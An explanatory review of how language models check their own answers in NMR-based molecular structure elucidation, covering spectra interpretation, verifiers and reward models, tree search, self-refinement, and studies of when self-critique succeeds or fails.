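# Language models as judges of their own chemistry answers, and trained scorers as reward models in tree search

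## Finding a molecule's structure from its spectra, and checking the answer

Structure elucidation means working out which molecule produced a set of spectra. Chemists do this whenever they make a compound, or extract one from a plant, and need to know what they have. It is a standard exercise in chemistry degrees, and Guo, Nan and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can LLMs Solve Molecule Puzzles?* that a single exam question of this kind takes a student 10 to 15 minutes. They gave the task to large language models, which read the data and reply with a proposed molecule.

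A proposed molecule is not much use until someone has checked it. A benchmark includes the right answer, but a laboratory can only compare the molecule with the measured spectra. The language model can make that comparison itself, or it can be left to a fixed rule, a program that simulates spectra, or a second model trained for the job. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a trained model in K-MSE, the system they present in *Boosting LLM's Molecular Structure Elucidation with Knowledge Enhanced Tree Search Reasoning*, to steer a search over candidate answers. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each of these methods, and much of the disagreement is about how much chemistry a check requires.

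### What the formula and the spectra show

The molecular formula, which chemists usually get from mass spectrometry, lists how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. It also determines the total number of rings and extra bonds, called the degree of unsaturation. An open chain of four carbon atoms joined by single bonds can hold ten hydrogens (2 × 4 + 2), and adding oxygen atoms does not change that number. Each ring or double bond reduces it by two, so a molecule of formula C4H8O2, with eight hydrogens, has one ring or one double bond. The formula does not determine how the atoms connect. Molecules with the same formula but different connections are called isomers, and their properties can differ greatly. For example, a nail-varnish solvent and the acid that makes butter smell rancid are both C4H8O2.

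An infrared spectrum records which frequencies of infrared light a sample absorbs. Different bonds absorb in different ranges, so the spectrum shows which functional groups (small recurring groups of atoms such as O–H or C=O) the molecule probably contains. It gives much less information about where those groups are in the molecule.

For that, chemists turn to nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR. The instrument holds the sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the frequencies at which the nuclei of one element respond. Proton NMR does this for hydrogen, and the spectrum carries four kinds of information:

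- The number of signals gives the number of chemically different surroundings in which hydrogen atoms sit, as long as no signals overlap.
- The area under a signal, its integral, is proportional to the number of hydrogens behind it.
- Hydrogens on the neighbouring carbon split a signal into several lines. In simple cases n neighbours give n + 1 lines, so two neighbours produce a triplet, three produce a quartet, and a signal with no neighbours stays a single line, or singlet.
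- The position of a signal, its chemical shift, depends on the electrons around the nucleus. Chemists state it in parts per million (ppm) from a reference compound whose signal they set at zero. A nearby oxygen atom pushes the shift up.

Carbon NMR does the same for carbon atoms. The usual form shows one unsplit line for each distinct kind of carbon, and the heights of the lines don't reliably show how many atoms produced them.

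### Writing molecules down and comparing them

Language models output text, so they usually give their answers in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, and parentheses for a branch, while hydrogens are implied. The same molecule can be written in more than one way. Ethyl acetate, for example, is CC(=O)OCC from one end and CCOC(C)=O from the other. Software therefore converts every string to one standard ("canonical") form before comparing them. Exact-match accuracy, the strictest measure of success, is the share of problems on which the proposed molecule has the same canonical form as the true one.

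Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct structure, so most studies also report fingerprint similarity. A fingerprint is a list of the structural features a molecule has. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one has *a* features, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the score is *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*), which ranges from 0 to 1.

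The similarity score depends heavily on which fingerprint is used, because each counts different features. Morgan fingerprints record the atoms within a set number of bonds of each atom, while MACCS fingerprints use a fixed list of fewer than 170 features. When Guo and colleagues scored one set of answers from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, the average similarity to the correct structures was 0.431 by MACCS and 0.232 by Morgan.

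### Two esters that pass the same counts

Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate are both esters with the formula C4H8O2. In an ester, a C(=O)O unit links two carbon groups. In ethyl acetate, an ethyl group (CH2CH3) is on the oxygen side of this unit and a methyl group (CH3) is on the carbon side. In methyl propanoate, the two groups are swapped. NP-MRD, a database of natural-product NMR spectra, lists methyl propanoate as CCC(=O)OC.

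*Exercise plus Solution Quick overview*, an nmr.tips exercise from the Technical University of Munich, gives a measured proton spectrum of one of the two, and the task is to find the structure. The spectrum has three signals, with areas of 5.10, 7.65 and 7.67 in arbitrary units. The total is 20.42 for eight hydrogens, or 2.55 each, so the signals stand for two, three and three hydrogens. One of the three-hydrogen signals is a singlet, so it is a methyl group with no hydrogens on the adjacent atom. The other is a triplet, so it is a methyl group beside a CH2. The two-hydrogen signal is that CH2, which the neighbouring methyl group splits into a quartet.

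That gives an ethyl group and a lone methyl group. The remaining carbon, two oxygens and double bond can only form a C(=O)O unit. This unit fits between the two groups either way round, which leaves two candidate structures that the arithmetic used so far can't distinguish.

Chemical shift distinguishes them. The values below come from two sets of teaching notes by Brown, *1H NMR spectrum of ethyl ethanoate CH3COOCH2CH3* (ethyl ethanoate is another name for ethyl acetate) and *The 1H NMR spectrum of methyl propanoate CH3CH2COOCH3*.

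| Signal | Hydrogens | Ethyl acetate | Methyl propanoate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone CH3, singlet | 3 | 2.04 ppm | 3.67 ppm |
| CH2, quartet | 2 | 4.10 ppm | 2.32 ppm |
| CH3 beside CH2, triplet | 3 | 1.26 ppm | 1.15 ppm |

The Munich spectrum has its quartet at 4.14 ppm and its singlet at about 2.07, so the sample is ethyl acetate. A chemist without the table could reach the same answer with Shoolery's rule, which estimates the shift of a CH2 group by adding a fixed contribution for each neighbour to a base value. The rule gives 0.23 + 0.47 + 3.13 = 3.83 ppm for ethyl acetate and 0.23 + 0.47 + 1.55 = 2.25 ppm for methyl propanoate. The ethyl acetate estimate is off from the measured value by 0.31 ppm, and the methyl propanoate estimate by 1.89. An estimate this rough is good enough when the candidates' predicted shifts are far apart, but it would not help if they differed by only a tenth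 of a ppm.

Counting carbon NMR lines does not distinguish methyl propanoate from ethyl acetate either. Brown's *The 13C NMR spectrum of methyl propanoate CH3CH2COOCH3* shows four lines for four different carbons, and ethyl acetate also has four. A coarse table of shifts does not help, because Chemguide's *C-13 NMR* puts carbons with a single bond to oxygen between 50 and 90 ppm, and each ester has one such carbon besides its C=O. Distinguishing them requires finer values, since the corresponding lines lie less than ten ppm apart. Their infrared spectra show the same main groups.

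Suppose a language model wrongly identifies the molecule in the Munich spectrum as methyl propanoate. That answer passes all four automatic checks in the system that Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026) describe in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*. The candidate's formula must match exactly, and the recorded degree of unsaturation must agree with the formula. The proton integrals must account for all the hydrogens, give or take one, with an allowance for hydrogens that NMR can miss. The numbers of distinct hydrogen and carbon environments must fit the candidate's symmetry.

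Such checks still rule out many wrong answers. Butanoic acid is also C4H8O2, but it has four kinds of hydrogen and the spectrum has three signals. The ring-shaped solvent 1,4-dioxane has the same formula but only one kind of hydrogen, so it doesn't fit either. An ordinary program can count these without error, but a language model may not. When Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MolQuest*, used language models to extract data from chemistry papers, the models made significant mistakes in counting the atoms in SMILES strings, and people had to correct them.

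Checks that need chemical knowledge are harder to provide, but the knowledge can come from a forward model instead of a language model. A forward model is a program or trained model that predicts the spectrum of a proposed molecule. Shoolery's rule is a very small one, and larger ones predict every peak.

### Verifiers, and what to do with their verdicts

A verifier is any model, rule or simulation that judges whether an answer or a step is right. A scorer is a verifier that returns a number and was trained separately from the answering model. If the number guides a search or a training run, the scorer is a reward model. An outcome reward model scores the final answer, in this case the molecule, while a process reward model scores individual steps, such as assigning the quartet at 4.14 ppm to a CH2 next to oxygen.

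A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score answers, either its own or another model's. Judging its own answer without outside information is called self-critique. In self-refinement, the model then uses its critique to rewrite the answer, and may repeat the cycle.

The simplest way to turn verdicts into better answers is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Voting, also known as self-consistency, uses no verifier and keeps the most common answer. Suppose a model produces eight answers to the Munich exercise, five methyl propanoate and three ethyl acetate. Voting returns methyl propanoate. Best-of-N with the four counting checks ends in a tie because all eight answers pass. Best-of-N with Shoolery's rule as the judge returns ethyl acetate. If all eight answers had been methyl propanoate, no verifier could have corrected the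 result, because best-of-N can only select from the sampled answers.

### Searching a tree of answers

Tree search builds on near misses, whereas best-of-N draws each answer independently. In some versions of tree search, each node holds a partial solution. In the version most relevant to this task, each node holds a complete answer, and the nodes below it hold attempts to improve it. Monte Carlo tree search grows such a tree by repeating a cycle of four steps.

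1. **Selection.** The program picks a node to work on. It favours nodes with high values but adds a bonus for nodes it has seldom visited, so that one early favourite does not absorb all the effort.
2. **Expansion.** The language model criticises the answer in that node and writes a new one, which becomes a new node underneath.
3. **Evaluation.** The new answer receives a score.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program carries the score upwards, adjusting the value of the parent, then of the parent's parent, and so on to the top. The new values change which node it selects in the next round.

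After a set number of rounds the program stops and returns an answer, typically the one with the highest score.

A board-game program can get a score by playing on to the end and seeing who won. There is no equivalent for an unknown molecule, so a verifier has to supply the score. That score affects which node the search improves, what values travel up the tree, and which answer is finally picked. Suppose the correct molecule is ethyl acetate. The tree's top node holds methyl propanoate, and its second node, after one round of criticism, holds ethyl acetate. If the score reflects chemical shifts, the search will return ethyl acetate. A score that reflects only the counts gives no basis for choosing between them. If the score is unrelated to correctness, extra rounds of search mostly add wrong answers to choose from. Zhuang and colleagues therefore treat an accurate reward model as a precondition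 for tree search.

### The MolPuzzle benchmark

Much of the early evidence on these methods comes from MolPuzzle, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues built from the textbook *Organic Structures from Spectra*. Its questions cover three stages: drawing conclusions from the formula, reading the spectra, and assembling the molecule from fragments. There is also a full-puzzle setting, in which the model must determine the complete structure. The reported size of the set varies. Guo and colleagues started from 234 molecules, report 217 puzzles in their main statistics, and give a final figure of 200 in an appendix. Zhuang and colleagues used 216 for the full puzzle, supplying the formula and both NMR spectra as text and the infrared spectrum as an image.

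In the original tests, GPT-4o got 1.4% of the full puzzles exactly right. The human figure of 66.7% comes from only six graduate students, who each solved one complete puzzle. Zhuang and colleagues later measured 27.8% for GPT-4o when it was prompted only to reason step by step. They gave the model text input, which probably explains much of the increase, because Guo and colleagues had found that it struggled most with reading NMR peaks from images. However, the solving procedure also differed.

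Some of the spectra in MolPuzzle are simulated, so Zhuang and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as a product of experimental studies. According to the appendix by Guo and colleagues, some spectra come from public sources, chiefly the PubChem database, and simulation filled the gaps. Some of the proton and carbon spectra are simulated text, and the NMR data for the assembly stage came from nmrdb, an online simulator. The appendix does not list how many spectra are of each kind. The K-MSE scorer was also trained on spectra made with nmrdb.

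Good results on simulated spectra are weak evidence of how a model will perform on measured ones, because simulated spectra are cleaner. *NMR-Solver* (2025) notes that most computational methods have been tested only on simulated data, and that earlier models may have fitted idealised features of simulated proton signals. The most extreme example is in *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* (2025), where a model trained on simulated spectra reached a structure accuracy of 60.4% on simulated test data and 0.0% on measured data. After further training on a very small set of measured spectra, it had the right molecule among its top 15 guesses in 21.5% of the measured cases. That model was built to predict structures directly from spectra, so a general language model, or a scorer that only compares candidates, may not show the same drop.

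Newer benchmarks use measured data throughout. MolQuest, from March 2026, has 530 cases taken from the supporting information of recent chemistry papers, and the model has to request each spectrum as it works. Han and colleagues tested twelve models from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best model identified about half of the molecules, and most of the others identified fewer than 30%.

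## The case for self-critique

A language model that proposes the wrong molecule may still detect the mistake when asked whether its answer fits the spectra. If so, using the model as its own verifier takes the fewest resources, since it needs no simulator or second model. Proponents expect self-critique to work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

### Why checking can be easier

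A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. To check a proposed route, you only have to follow it link by link. Finding a valid one can mean trying a huge number of candidates, and no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In an experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small language model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid routes.

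Anyone with a reliable checker can also find answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so finding an answer differs from checking one only in the search it requires. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this point and adds that an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the chosen answer but can't guarantee a correct one. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), producing an answer is harder than checking one when a question has a single right answer, assuming P ≠ NP. With many right answers, producing can become easier than checking, because the model needs to find only one of them, while a judge has to get the borderline cases right. Structure elucidation has one right answer, so it looks like a good case for self-critique.

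However, unlike the rule for checking a Hamiltonian cycle, the rule for checking a molecule is not part of the question. To reject methyl propanoate for the Munich spectrum, a judge has to know that a CH2 group next to oxygen gives a signal near 4 ppm, a fact that is in neither the formula nor the spectrum.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested how much a model has to know before it can check a fact. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, which supports self-critique, but a model still needs enough coverage of a fact in its training data to check it. When Davidson and colleagues questioned commercial models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, the models could both state and check facts with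 plenty of coverage. With less coverage they could only check facts, and with very little they could do neither.

Wrong answers are also harder to reject when they are plausible. A model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London", and its own mistakes are probably more like the second. So the argument that checking is easy applies to a chemistry model only where it has seen enough chemistry to recognise a plausible error.

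### Self-Refine

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 turned the argument into working methods. The models they used are long out of date and so are the scores, but newer systems still use the designs. The simplest is a loop that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from one model and three prompts:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model reads the task and the answer, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to name a specific fault and suggest a specific change.
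3. The model reads the task again, with all earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that nothing needs changing, or until a limit of four rounds.

In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. Its feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would give the same result. The model then rewrites the program to use the formula, without any additional training.

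Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks. The table gives scores before and after refinement.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 required concepts | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
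| Making code faster | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The dialogue and maths scores are on different scales. Each model's two dialogue scores add up to 100 because they come from a head-to-head comparison, so GPT-4's gain of 49.2 points means that judges preferred the refined reply about three times in four. The maths scores are the share of problems solved, and the gain on them is close to zero.

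Refinement helped most where the faults were visible in the text. A model that has to mention 30 concepts in a sentence can check which are missing. A wrong step in a calculation is harder to spot, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points, so the model could repair some errors it had failed to detect. Of the 35 failures in maths and code optimisation that Madaan and colleagues examined, 94% were caused by faulty feedback and 6% by poor rewriting.

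Two of the paper's controls favour self-critique. Human judges preferred one refined ChatGPT answer to all four unrefined ones, so the benefit did not come just from producing more text. On the sentiment task, ChatGPT's score fell from 43.2 to 31.2 with vague feedback and to zero with no feedback. But structure elucidation is more like the maths problems than the dialogue, because a wrong structure can come with reasoning that reads well.

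### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 judge unfinished answers, rather than finished ones as in Self-Refine, so that a search could drop bad starts early. The main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

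At each step, GPT-4 proposed several moves. It then looked at the numbers each move would leave and rated the chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collected three ratings per move, kept the five best positions and continued from those.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it reasoned step by step in a single attempt, 9% when it voted over 100 attempts, and 74% with tree search. A perfect judge picking the best of 100 independent attempts would have reached 49%, so GPT-4's imperfect ratings helped more during the search than perfect ratings would have helped at the end. This is probably because about 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first step. A rough rating at that step can stop the search from continuing a failed attempt, which even a perfect judge couldn't rescue at the end.

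Results from the game also fit the theory that judging is easier than proposing. When Yao and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the proposer but replaced the judge with the weaker GPT-3.5, the success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. When GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 judged, it was 31%.

But rating a position in this game takes only arithmetic, which GPT-4 could do, while rating one in a crossword takes vocabulary. In crosswords, tree search raised the share of correct words from 15.6% to 60% and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, against almost none without it. The ratings helped, since the share of correct words fell to 41.5% when the program stopped discarding positions that GPT-4 called impossible. Yet some of those positions were right. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the program kept such positions, the search found the full solution to three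 puzzles that it had otherwise missed.

The gains on two standard benchmarks were small. Scores rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Yao and colleagues attribute the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply. A chemistry model that hasn't learned chemical shifts has much the same problem.

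### Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions*. Each node of their tree holds a complete answer, as in K-MSE, but the model that wrote the answer also scores it, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Left alone, the model gave nearly everything similar marks, which is no use to a search. Zhang and colleagues therefore told it to be harsh and never to award full marks, and the program cut any score above 95. It also asked for a score several times and combined the results cautiously. If *R* is the set of scores for an answer *a*, the value of the answer is

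Q(a) = ½ (min R + mean R).

Suppose an answer receives scores of 70, 60 and 20. Q is the average of the lowest score, 20, and the mean, 50, so Q is 35. The one low score pulls Q well below the mean, which protects the search against an answer that scores well only some of the time.

After each rewrite the program updates the parent as well:

Q′(a) = ½ (Q(a) + the highest Q among its children).

If the best rewrite of that answer has a value of 65, the parent rises from 35 to 50. An answer thus gains value when it leads to a better one. The program chooses the next node by this value plus the usual bonus for seldom-visited nodes:

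UCT(a) = Q(a) + c √((ln N(parent) + 1) / (N(a) + ε)).

N is the number of visits, c sets the size of the bonus, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The model was LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | One self-refinement | Tree, 4 rounds | Tree, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
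| GSM-Hard | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.9 | 45.5 |
| MATH | 24.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 | 58.2 |
| Math Odyssey | 17.2 | 30.3 | 40.1 | 49.4 |
| AIME | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The biggest gain was on the second-hardest of MATH's five levels, from 16.6% to 54.0%. Tree search added only 6.5 points on OlympiadBench. On GSM8K and Math Odyssey, the small model roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models in the world.

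These are the largest gains any of the three systems reported on ordinary maths benchmarks, and the hardest to interpret. Eight rounds produce many answers to each problem, so the result depends on which answer counts as final. Zhang and colleagues write only that the program picks the best answers "according to Q values or other conditions". They did not compare the tree with a vote over the same number of independent attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sampling more answers, and their results don't show how much the self-assigned score contributed.

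*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that tree search works best when the final answer can be reliably checked, for example with a unit test for a program. A model's score for its own answer is reliable only if the model is a good judge.

### Training a model to judge itself

Advocates of self-critique now accept that models often start out as poor judges of their own work, and propose training them to do better. The best-known example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Before this training, a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

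Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and training rewarded the verifier for scores close to theirs. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score while listing errors that weren't there. To fix this, they added a "meta-verifier", trained on further expert scores, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

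The proof-writing model then learned to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward, if the format is right, is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score).

The verifier supplies the proof score. The assessment score is high when the model's own score for the proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the model's analysis sound. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect gets a reward of 0. The reward rises to as much as 0.24 if the model instead rates the proof as a failure and explains why it fails, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Assessing a failed proof accurately therefore earns a small reward, and the best way to earn more is to find the faults and fix them before answering.

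The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started from 64 proofs, wrote 64 assessments of each and refined the best. It repeated this until one proof passed all 64 assessments or the search had run for 16 rounds.

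In another test, the model worked on each problem in 32 separate threads and picked the proof it scored highest. The chosen proofs were clearly better than the average proof, but this is weaker evidence because the group measured quality with its own verifier, whose verdicts the model had learned to match. Shao and colleagues also don't report a version trained without the 0.24 term, so their results don't show how much the reward for honest assessment added.

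Later work from Nvidia suggests that this term may not be essential. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained with largely the same reward, but with the weight on self-assessment set to zero. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold threshold. The system still depended heavily on models checking proofs. Two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave full marks. One of those versions was trained on worked examples, more than half of which were assessments of proofs.

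Those judges and a separate panel of models both put the system's total at about 32 points. The two extra points came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Both sets of judges made the same error, so asking for more opinions of the same kind would probably not have removed it. Proof checking is also still hard for general models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts a verdict as right only if the reasons and the location of the error also agree with expert notes. By that standard, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected 55.8% of flawed proofs.

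Training a model to judge answers needs no human graders when the problems have short final answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models answer maths problems, compared the answers with an answer key, and rewarded the models only for correctly judging whether each answer was right. The models became better judges and, more surprisingly, solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The largest model averaged 38.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

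Chen and colleagues concluded that training a model to solve problems does little for its judgement, but their results are a bit more mixed. When the models judged another model's solutions, this training barely changed the smallest model's accuracy and lowered the middle one's, but it raised the largest one's from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% that came from training on judgement.

The benefit at answer time was modest. When the smallest model combined its verdicts with a vote over its answers, its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 55.2% to 56.4%. Without the training, adding the verdicts barely raised scores, and on one benchmark it lowered the score by 3.6 points.

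Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, made this kind of training faster by having the model write its answer and its verdict on that answer in one pass. The reward is 1 for a correct answer that the model judges correct, 0.5 for a correct answer that it judges incorrect, 0.25 for an incorrect answer that it judges incorrect, and 0 for an incorrect answer that it judges correct. Training took 51% to 71% as long as with earlier methods.

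### Whether this is still self-critique

DeepSeekMath-V2 judges a proof using only the problem and the proof itself, with no answer key or outside tool, so this is self-critique by the usual definition. The Nvidia system is a less clear case because one version of the model often judges what another version wrote.

However, the training relied heavily on outside help. Shao and colleagues used expert scores at first, then replaced the human labels with an automatic procedure in their last two rounds of training. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used answer keys. These results therefore support the claim that a model can learn to judge from marked examples and then judge without marks. This is narrower than the original hope, which the results don't support, that a model can judge its answers well just because judging is easier than answering.

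Supporters of self-critique and supporters of a separate trained scorer now both train the judge on known answers. Their remaining disagreement is over whether the judge should be the same model that writes the answers. Chemistry could supply training labels without human graders, because exact match with a known answer marks each response right or wrong. These labels would not show whether the model's reasoning was sound, which Shao and colleagues needed experts to judge. All four groups trained and tested their models on mathematics, and Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the benefits carry over to other fields.

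## The case that self-critique fails without specialist knowledge

DeepSeekMath-V2 had to learn from marked proofs before it could judge its own. Prompting a general language model to look for mistakes in its own answer, which the K-MSE paper tested on spectra, avoids that training. Sceptics argue that such prompting fails when the model lacks the knowledge to check its answer. Much of their evidence comes from arithmetic, puzzles and general knowledge, where large sets of marked questions are easier to find than in chemistry.

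### Revision with and without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, criticise their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. In one version, a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

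| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Revision raised every score when an answer key was used and lowered every score without one. The key keeps right answers from being changed, so revision can only add to them, and even a random new guess will sometimes fix a wrong answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

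Some of these losses are too small to mean much. The GPT-4 tests used 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA, so the fall from 82% to 80% is four questions. The wording of the request also matters. Huang and colleagues think that asking for a review can push a model towards another option, which would explain GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA. They tried three wordings on GPT-4 Turbo, and its score fell by only 0.5 to 3 points after two rounds. Llama-2, a weaker open model, lost more than 20 points with every wording.

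### Puzzles with an exact checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used tasks for which a short program can check any answer. They included the Game of 24, graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same planning problem with the names disguised). GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it, repeating this until it accepted an answer or 15 rounds had passed. The table gives the percentage of the 100 problems solved in each task.

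| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Exact checker, feedback "wrong" only | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker | Vote over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks. The two Blocksworld results are the most relevant to chemistry, because the two versions of the task have the same logic and differ only in vocabulary. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans when they were about blocks, and 97% when the names were disguised. A judge that could follow the rules would have done equally well on both, so GPT-4 was probably relying on familiarity with the usual version.

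When GPT-4 judged answers to graph-colouring problems, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Checking an answer only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, but GPT-4's criticisms often cited links that did not exist. Its overall accuracy as a judge was still 72%, because most of the answers it saw were wrong and it rejected nearly everything.

On the Game of 24, GPT-4 judged 87% of answers correctly, accepting 10.4% of the wrong answers and rejecting 20.7% of the right ones. Only about 5 in 100 of its first answers were right. At those error rates, it would accept four of the five right answers and about ten of the 95 wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any chemistry model whose first answers are mostly wrong.

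This seems to contradict *Tree of Thoughts*, in which GPT-4 solved 74% of the same 100 puzzles while judging its own work, but the two systems used its judgements differently. *Tree of Thoughts* combined several ratings of each position and continued from several positions, so a single bad rating rarely decided the outcome. In the loop that Stechly and colleagues built, the attempt ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer.

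Stechly and colleagues also conclude that success depends on having enough guesses and an exact checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Three of their tasks fit this conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error in the plan raised the score from 60% to 87%, so detailed feedback can help if it is correct. However, *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models given high-quality outside feedback over several rounds still levelled off below the score they could in theory have reached.

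### Where the earlier successes came from

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the papers that had reported successful self-correction. They found no major study in which a model improved its best first answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. In some of the studies, the system had used the correct answers. The RCI method used them to decide when to stop revising, as did the version with the answer key that Huang and colleagues ran. In one experiment with the Reflexion method, the feedback was whether the response exactly matched the correct answer.

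Other studies had started from poor first answers. According to Kamoi and colleagues, the first prompts in *Self-Refine* contained weak or even wrong instructions and examples, while the refinement prompts were sound. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this on the required-concepts task, where refinement had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain on this task therefore came from better instructions.

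Kamoi and colleagues also complain that few studies compared self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues made one such comparison on GSM8K. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, scored 83.0%, while a simple vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

According to the survey, self-correction can still work when a model can split an answer into parts and check each one easily, as with a list of politicians born in New York. It also works with reliable outside feedback, or after training on large sets of corrections. A proposed molecule only partly fits the first case, because the formula and the number of signals are easy to check separately but the chemical shifts are not.

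### Results from newer models

Later studies mostly confirm that a model gains little by rereading its answer, but their results differ on how general this is. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer questions, then see their answers again with the chance to change them. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, the average person improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' score changes ranged from −1.4 to +0.5 points. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

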